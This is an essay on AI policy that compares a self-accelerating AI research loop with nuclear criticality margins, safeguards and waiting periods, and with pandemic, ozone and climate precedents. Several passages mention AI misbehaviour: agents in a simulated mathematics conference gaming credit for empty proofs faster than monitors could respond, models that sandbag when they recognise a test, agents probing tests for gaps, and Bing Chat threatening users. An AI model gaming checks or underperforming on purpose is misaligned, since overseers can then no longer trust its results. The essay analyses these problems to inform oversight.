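A nuclear plant can use a small fixed margin because analysts know roughly how wrong their calculations tend to be. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document* (2006), nuclear data are generally accurate to no better than 1 or 2%. Mistakes in computer codes have occasionally changed k by about as much, and comparisons with experiments typically show biases and spreads of a few percent. The draft therefore sets a minimum margin of 0.02, even under the best conditions.

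Those figures rest on a large body of experiments. The 2025 edition of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Criticality Safety Benchmark Evaluation Project (ICSBEP) Handbook* specifies 5,184 critical, near-critical or subcritical configurations. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* lists recurring mistakes that analysts make with such experiments, including choosing unsuitable ones and failing to notice gaps in the evidence.

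AI has no such benchmarks. Nobody knows of a lab whose R_AI was exactly 1, so nobody can check whether a method of estimating R_AI gives the right answer at that value. Labs could set up small closed loops, in which AI agents improve a small model on a fixed number of chips, as Fermi built thirty piles too small to sustain a reaction. But nobody has a theory for AI equivalent to Fermi's theory of how k depends on a pile's size.

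Researchers haven't agreed on an equation either. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which growth becomes fully explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks. That figure leaves out bottlenecks from tasks that only humans can do, although the economists who built the model believe these bottlenecks are important.

Even within a single model, the uncertainty is much larger than in a criticality code. Dividing the 9% gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimated by their 15% threshold gives 0.6, a ratio that plays the same role as R_AI. The other estimates given earlier go as low as 4% for the gain and range from 7% to 18% for the threshold, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3. That range is more than 20 times as wide as the usual nuclear margin of 0.05, and it includes the critical value of 1.

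A regulator who copied the nuclear formula would have to allow for an error of about 0.7, the distance from 0.6 to 1.3. The ceiling would then be

1 − 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.25

and a lab with an estimate of 0.6 would have to stop. This result comes almost entirely from ignorance, since it doesn't show that the loop is near the threshold. In a chemical plant, erring so far on the safe side might mean buying a narrower tank. Halting AI development would cost vastly more, so people would have to ask how probable the harm is, a question that criticality engineers can usually avoid.

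The formula would still give labs a useful incentive to publish data that reduces the uncertainty. If they cut it to 0.2, the ceiling would rise to 0.75 and the lab at 0.6 could continue.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft distinguishes how far a system is from critical from how safe it is, and this distinction may be more useful for AI than the number. A vessel of dry uranium oxide powder can be far below critical and still be unsafe, because adding water could make it critical. Natural uranium in ordinary water is quite safe even when its k is close to 1, because k will never exceed 1. For AI, the equivalent question is how much R_AI could rise after one plausible change. A lab with an R_AI of 0.75 is not safe if better checking of its AI's work could raise it to 1.2, as in the earlier example. A safety assessment should therefore cover the lab as it would be after its next improvements,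 just as a criticality analyst calculates k for the worst credible condition.

### Whether two safeguards can fail independently

The double contingency principle relies on the two failures being independent. If two AI monitors each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, both will miss one dangerous action in 10,000. But if a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects both, they will both miss about one in 900.

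Shared causes of failure are likely in AI because, as Pesce points out, companies build on the same handful of models, so one flaw can appear everywhere at once. American nuclear regulators doubt that related actions by one person are independent enough, and two copies of one model checking each other are even less independent. An AI agent that can attempt a test many times may well find the gaps in it, whereas uranium that gets past one barrier doesn't search for a way past the next. Pesce compares a test that an agent has gamed to a sensor that gives false readings.

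Safeguards can also fail together when a process is too fast for all of them. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, and one sent the organisers a proposed fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and people read the complaints only afterwards. The organisers had a monitor, a channel for complaints and a record of events, but all of these depended on someone checking them in time.

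A rule that paused the contest until someone had read each complaint would have worked at any speed. It resembles the automatic rod in Fermi's pile, which dropped without anyone having to decide.

Safeguards that work in different ways are also more likely to be independent. One example is a program that checks mathematical proofs, which Pesce recommends because it is only a few thousand lines long and stays outside the improvement loop. An AI agent can't use persuasion to get a false step past it. But the program can check only what someone has specified mathematically, and nobody has done that for a safe successor model. A limit on the chips an agent can access is cruder but covers more cases, just as a pipe too narrow to sustain a chain reaction is safe whoever fills it. Double contingency is therefore worth applying to AI, provided that labs test whether their safeguards fail together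 rather than just counting them.

### How much a 14-day wait slows growth

Parekh illustrates the waiting period with a picture of Amodei lowering control rods into the AI loop. Delayed neutrons are a better comparison. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so it lowers k and can stop the reaction. A wait mainly lengthens τ, the time between generations, and leaves R_AI as it was. When research is very fast, adding a wait of w days changes the growth rate from ln(R_AI) / τ to

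ln(R_AI) / (τ + w)

The new rate is τ / (τ + w) of the old one, whatever R_AI is. The cycle lengths below are illustrative.

| Cycle without a wait | Wait | Reduction in growth rate | Doubling time at R_AI = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 14 days | 7% | 3.6 years becomes 3.9 years |
| 180 days | 90 days | 33% | 3.6 years becomes 5.4 years |
| 14 days | 14 days | 50% | 3.3 months becomes 6.7 months |
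| 14 days | 90 days | 87% | 3.3 months becomes 2.1 years |

A wait matters less when research is slow enough that the cycle is not the main limit. With vσ = 1 per year and R_AI = 1.1, Burtsev's formula gives a reduction of about 3% for the 180-day cycle and 4% for the 14-day cycle.

These calculations assume that no unused ideas pile up during the wait. Häggström makes the same assumption when he counts the days gained, and calls it optimistic. If researchers keep accumulating ideas with older models and apply them all as soon as the wait ends, they will recover part of the lost time.

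Delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable because operators use the extra time to move the rods. Similarly, a wait before using a new AI model has limited value unless someone can examine the model during that time and has the power to postpone its use. Anthropic can do this for its own models. The legislation Amodei proposes would also let a government agency extend the wait substantially.

### Rival labs and models that notice a test

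Criticality engineers must consider neutrons that leak from one tank into another, but the same company usually owns both tanks. AI labs also affect one another, but no one controls all of them. Using illustrative inputs, Burtsev simulated three research groups that are each below the threshold and exchange improvements freely. Superintelligence arrived after 12.6 years in this scenario, compared with 16.5 years when the groups were more closed and one of them started exactly at the threshold.

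The same links make a wait by one company somewhat more effective than one might expect. In the earlier example, two labs each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own work and gain 0.4 from the other's. Suppose both have 14-day cycles. If one lab waits 14 days before using its own new models, their common growth rate falls by 23%, compared with 39% if both wait. But a rival that learned nothing from the waiting lab wouldn't slow down and would gain ground. Häggström criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer waits without guarantees from competitors, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

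Guarantees would be difficult to verify because companies can train a frontier model in the same data centres and on the same chips they use for ordinary AI work, as EM360Tech notes.

Uranium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model that recognises a test may do worse on purpose. It may also score well by exploiting a flaw, as the agents at the simulated conference did. Companies would likewise be tempted to misstate their figures if a law restricted labs with a high R_AI, since they estimate many of the inputs themselves. The start and end dates of training runs are harder to misstate, because electricity use and staff records would also have to match.

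## What the pandemic, ozone and climate cases can and cannot teach about AI

Many people who think the world is reacting too slowly to AI compare the present to February 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading and most governments were still waiting to act. The comparison is mainly about how people respond to fast growth, so it could still describe governments accurately even if AI grows nothing like a virus.

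### The COVID-19 comparison and its critics

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), written during the first wave, DeepMind AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic with a "slow takeoff" of AI, in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. A slow takeoff should give institutions time to learn from experience, notice warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna pointed out that COVID-19 had given them the same opportunities. Governments had dealt with SARS, and Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China. Most still failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, and as late as March people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu".

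Experience did help in Taiwan and South Korea, where the earlier outbreaks closely resembled the new one. In a later review of her post, Krakovna took some hope from how much faster governments reacted to Omicron. But a faster reaction isn't necessarily better. England mostly held back that winter, which turned out well because the projections had been too high.

In a September 2025 blog post forecasting AI progress, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, wrote that talk of an AI bubble reminded him of early 2020, when commentators treated the pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend had made it obvious. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Schrittwieser extended that trend and expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, which they did.

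Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, told a wide audience in *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) that they were in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His main evidence was his own work, in which he would describe an app to an AI model, leave for four hours and come back to a finished product. He expected law, finance and medicine to go the same way within a few years. But programming suits AI unusually well, because a computer can test whether a program works.

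John Coogan, who presents a technology talk show, replied in *AI Is Not Covid* that COVID-19 cases followed a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. He expects AI to change society in a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. He also expects AI to affect people unevenly, whereas anyone could catch the virus. For example, he expects patients to still want a human surgeon.

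Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, objected that Shumer's opening with a pandemic frightens people and puts pressure on legislators to restrict AI. They accused him of wanting people to become "preppers", which is unfair, since most of his advice was to use AI more. Their better argument is that AI is useful, and they describe a father who used it to research his son's illness and find the right care. A virus does nothing for anyone, so the only downside of stopping it is the burden of the measures. Slowing AI also means losing whatever good it would have done in the meantime.

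### Two claims in one comparison

The comparison combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that people underestimate exponential growth, and the other is that AI's growth will continue.

Experiments support the first claim well, but the experimenters chose the growth rate and held it constant. Real growth can slow, as the spread of COVID-19 did after countries locked down in 2020.

*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, a blog post that credits the comparison to the philosopher William MacAskill, concedes that continued exponential growth is less certain for AI than it was for COVID-19. Its projection also shows how much a long extrapolation depends on the growth rate. The post says the length of AI's tasks doubles every seven months, then treats this as two doublings a year and arrives at a millionfold increase in a decade. Doubling every seven months would give an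 increase of about 145,000-fold, a seventh as much.

Coogan is right that such growth must end, but this doesn't tell anyone when. On a logistic curve with a ceiling K, a quantity N grows at the rate

r × (1 − N / K)

At 1% of its ceiling, logistic growth is only 1% slower than pure exponential growth, a difference nobody could detect in noisy data. In *All exponentials are eventually S-curves*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one commenter prefers the logistic model anyway because it at least includes an end to growth. But anyone who fits it to early data has to guess the ceiling. If Britain had about 54,000 infections by 12 March 2020, the ceiling of 80% of the population was still ten doublings away. Epidemiologists could still make a good guess at it, since a virus can't infect more people than there are, but nobody knows of a comparable ceiling for AI.

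The first wave also ended far below that ceiling, because people and governments changed their behaviour. Without those changes, the curve would have levelled off only after most of the population had caught the virus.

Even if AI's trends continue, rapid progress alone wouldn't show that AI research is sustaining its own acceleration. Schrittwieser's success is good evidence for extrapolating what models can do over a year or so, but much weaker evidence about that feedback loop.

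### Earlier outbreaks, a unit and a mechanism

Nobody has seen a lab's research become self-sustaining, so AI forecasters have no equivalent of SARS or the 1918 influenza. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider this a fundamental problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that forecasters can base a probability on similar past events, as car insurers do, or on a precise model, as in poker, but that forecasters have neither for AI risk.

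The ozone case shows that a good model can make up for missing precedents. Before 1974 nobody had seen chlorine damage an ozone layer, but chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory. The corresponding quantity in AI research is how strongly more capable AI raises research productivity, which nobody has measured well. The weak understanding of this mechanism is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of precedents.

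Epidemiologists also agreed on what they were trying to count. Early counts of infections were too low by a factor of ten or more, but more testing brought them closer to the truth. AI companies have no agreed unit for acceleration, and measuring more precisely wouldn't settle which measurement matters.

### Acting early and being able to stop

An earlier lockdown in England might also have been shorter, which suggests that mild AI measures now could avoid the need for harsher ones later. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on AI companies, argue similarly in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that governments that don't may have to take more onerous and less effective measures later.

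The reasoning behind lockdowns applies only partly to AI. With a reproduction number of 0.68 and a generation time of 6.5 days, infections halve about every 12 days, so a country that starts its lockdown with fewer infections can end it sooner. AI capability doesn't decline when a lab slows down, because the models and the researchers' ideas remain. An early slowdown therefore delays the danger without reducing it. The delay is worthwhile if people use it, for example, to fix insecure software or learn to control the models better.

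Most of the AI measures under discussion would be easy to undo in principle. A company can end a 14-day wait with an announcement, and a legislature can repeal a reporting rule, but governments may keep new powers. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government restricted encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Rolling back the restrictions took court rulings and executive action.

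The harm can be even harder to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A research discovery that has spread to several labs is just as permanent. On reversibility alone, a short wait looks better than either an irreversible release or a licensing system that might outlast the reasons for it.

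### What the ozone treaty had going for it

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific consensus, available alternatives and financial help for poorer countries. The consensus was less complete than this suggests, because scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole when negotiators finished the treaty.

The small number of producers probably helped more. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, only 46 countries ratified the protocol at first, but they included all the major producers. Similarly, a few companies build the most advanced AI, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Kapoor and Narayanan object that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, because the core techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months.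 This is a strong argument against trying to stop existing capabilities from spreading. But building more advanced models still takes enormous numbers of chips, so an agreement among a few producers could plausibly slow their development.

A bigger difficulty is that a spray can works about as well with butane as with CFCs, but a lab that wants to lead the field has no substitute for the most capable model. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that the chemical company DuPont spent years calling alternatives to CFCs technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after the protocol was signed. That account simplifies the history, since by 1986 DuPont was saying that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Still, the company had little reason to develop them before regulation created that market. The lack of a safer way to build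 advanced AI today is therefore weak evidence that none can be developed.

Some of the gases that replaced CFCs strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments had to amend the Montreal Protocol to restrict those too. A limit on pretraining could have a similar side effect if labs responded by relying more on reinforcement learning.

The ozone agreements also became stricter in stages. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Vienna Convention focused on research and left restrictions to later protocols, and that no country has withdrawn from the convention or the Montreal Protocol, though both allow it after four years. An AI treaty could likewise begin with shared measurements and add restrictions later. But 30 months passed between the convention and the Montreal Protocol, long enough for ten generations of AI models if each takes three months. At that rate,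 reviews every four years would be 16 generations apart. An AI agreement would therefore need a quick way to change its limits. The Montreal Protocol partly provides this, because a two-thirds majority can tighten the controls on a listed gas without a new round of ratifications.

### A cap on computing power

Climate negotiators can divide a carbon budget because warming depends on total emissions. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide limit on it. Chips can be counted and are hard to make, and large data centres are hard to hide.

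But unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, a unit of computing power has a larger effect each year. If algorithms become g times as efficient annually, then a fixed cap allows as much after t years as a cap of

original cap × g^t

would have allowed at the start. If efficiency triples every year, waiting three years is equivalent to raising the cap 27-fold. To keep the effective limit constant, regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year, or by 90% if efficiency rises tenfold. The problem would probably be smaller in practice, since a cap that also covered experiments would slow the search for better algorithms.

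Governments or labs would also have to agree on a level for the cap, which is harder if nobody knows where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, players cooperated even when they were unsure how large the loss would be, but uncertainty about where the threshold was undermined cooperation. For AI, the location of the threshold is very uncertain. Having only a handful of leading labs wouldn't by itself solve this, because the condition for cooperation that Barrett and Dannenberg derived doesn't depend on the number of players.

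A threshold can also turn out to be closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this with 750 people in a version of their earlier ten-round game. Players in groups of five each had 40 tokens and could contribute up to four a round. Some groups at first knew only that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was close to 150.

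| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that paid in at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 from the start | 64% |
| 100 to 200 from the start | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36% |

The warnings made players contribute much more, but they came late. A group that had contributed 60 tokens halfway through needed another 90, and the rules allowed at most 100 more. Certainty also helped less when the threshold was higher. Every group that knew the threshold was 100 tokens reached it, compared with 64% when it was 150. Measuring R_AI precisely might therefore achieve little if staying below the threshold meant giving up most of what the labs hope to gain. AI rivals also face a temptation the players lacked, because a lab or a country may expect to gain something by crossing the threshold first.

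*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that deeply uncertain tipping points are ineffective for setting goals. For AI, this is a reason to prefer limits that others can check, such as a cap on the number of chips or a minimum number of days between model generations. Governments could deny advanced chips to countries that stay outside an agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.

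### How much evidence a policy needs

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long, and warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce a risk afterwards. According to the 2026 edition, the evidence is now robust for some dangers, such as AI-generated media. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

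In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind address some risks now and defer others until there is more evidence. They expect to foresee the deferred risks in time, provided that safety research accelerates along with capabilities research. This expectation is itself a projection, and it would fail if AI sped up capabilities research much more than safety research.

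In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 other researchers argued that any highly committal policy should rest on strong evidence of the risks it addresses. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can prevent people from gathering the evidence. Companies hold much of that evidence and have little reason to share it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Even if each launch had a one-in-five chance of failing, there would be a 13% chance of nine successes in a row.

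Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering large models or reporting incidents, because these produce the missing evidence and a mistaken rule creates little more than extra paperwork. Of the 15 such measures they list, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and Britain had one.

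This is a good answer to much of the dilemma, although it includes no estimate of what the paperwork would cost. For the feedback loop in AI research, the list would also need items specifically covering how long a model generation takes and how much AI raises research output.

Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more evidence as a way to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 researchers had company affiliations that the researchers' article did not list. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Such interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

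Narayanan and Kapoor distrust projections, yet they support many of the same process rules, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, because these are useful whether or not AI proves dangerous. Beyond these rules, they would rely mainly on resilience, for example by strengthening the cyber defenses of hospitals and power grids. They oppose restricting who can obtain powerful AI, which they think would concentrate control and leave everyone vulnerable if a model leaked.

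Their objection to risk estimates is strongest against expensive measures. If estimates of a danger range from 0.1% to 10%, a precaution that costs 0.01% of the harm it would prevent is worthwhile even at the lowest estimate. Whether a precaution that costs 1% of the harm is worthwhile depends on whose estimate is right.

Resilience also protects better against misuse than against a feedback loop. Patching software limits what attackers can do with AI, but it doesn't slow AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

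In their 2026 essay, they set a higher bar for "extraordinary" interventions, meaning those that act on anticipated harm, burden people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of government. By these criteria, the legal waiting period Amodei proposes is only mildly extraordinary. It would act on anticipated harm, but it would burden the labs that run the feedback loop, and a legislature would have to pass it.

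### Which precedents people remember

Casper and colleagues cite tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate change, where the warnings were right. Kapoor and Narayanan, on the other side of the dispute, cite fears that now seem exaggerated, such as those about encryption and those behind a 1995 American bill whose first draft would have criminalised publishing bomb-making instructions on the internet.

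A list of famous cases can't show how often warnings come true. Suppose experts warn of 100 dangers, 20 of which are real, and people remember 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false alarms. They will remember 18 real dangers and 16 false alarms, so it will seem that more than half of all warnings come true, when only one in five does.

False alarms are easy to forget. In 2005 David Nabarro, who coordinated the United Nations' work on bird flu, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. No such pandemic followed. People who retell the story of early 2020 credit the commentators who were right about COVID-19, but seldom mention Nabarro's warning or check who was wrong about earlier outbreaks. People can also make the opposite error of mistaking a danger they averted for a false alarm.

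Precedents are more useful for showing what governments can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites a precedent for each article. It cautions that a precedent shows that governments could carry out the plan, not that the plan would work.

### Preparing without yet deploying

In 1976 the American government could have made its swine flu vaccine and stored it. AI policy can also separate preparing a measure from using it. The first *International AI Safety Report* describes early warning systems and frameworks in which new evidence of risk triggers specific measures. A legislature could, for example, authorise an agency to impose a waiting period on new models but keep the period at zero days until a measurement crossed a set level.

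Suppose that a danger doubles every six months and a new law takes 18 months to pass. The danger will grow eightfold by the time the law takes effect. If the law already exists and an agency needs a month to apply it, the danger will grow by only 12%. South Korea's emergency rules for approving tests saved time because they already existed.

A prepared measure can also become hard to stop, as the vaccination campaign did, so the law should specify what evidence would cancel the measure as well as what would trigger it. The trigger will be hard to choose while estimates of AI's acceleration depend so much on statistical assumptions. Requiring two different measurements to agree would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

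In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends a much easier way to prepare, which is to write down what one expects to happen and later compare it with what did. He wonders how much better the COVID-19 debate would have been if policymakers and commentators had done this routinely. Krakovna worries that people will keep dismissing each advance as not real AI. Sceptics could record now what they would count as acceleration by the end of 2027, and people who expect an acceleration could record what would change their minds.
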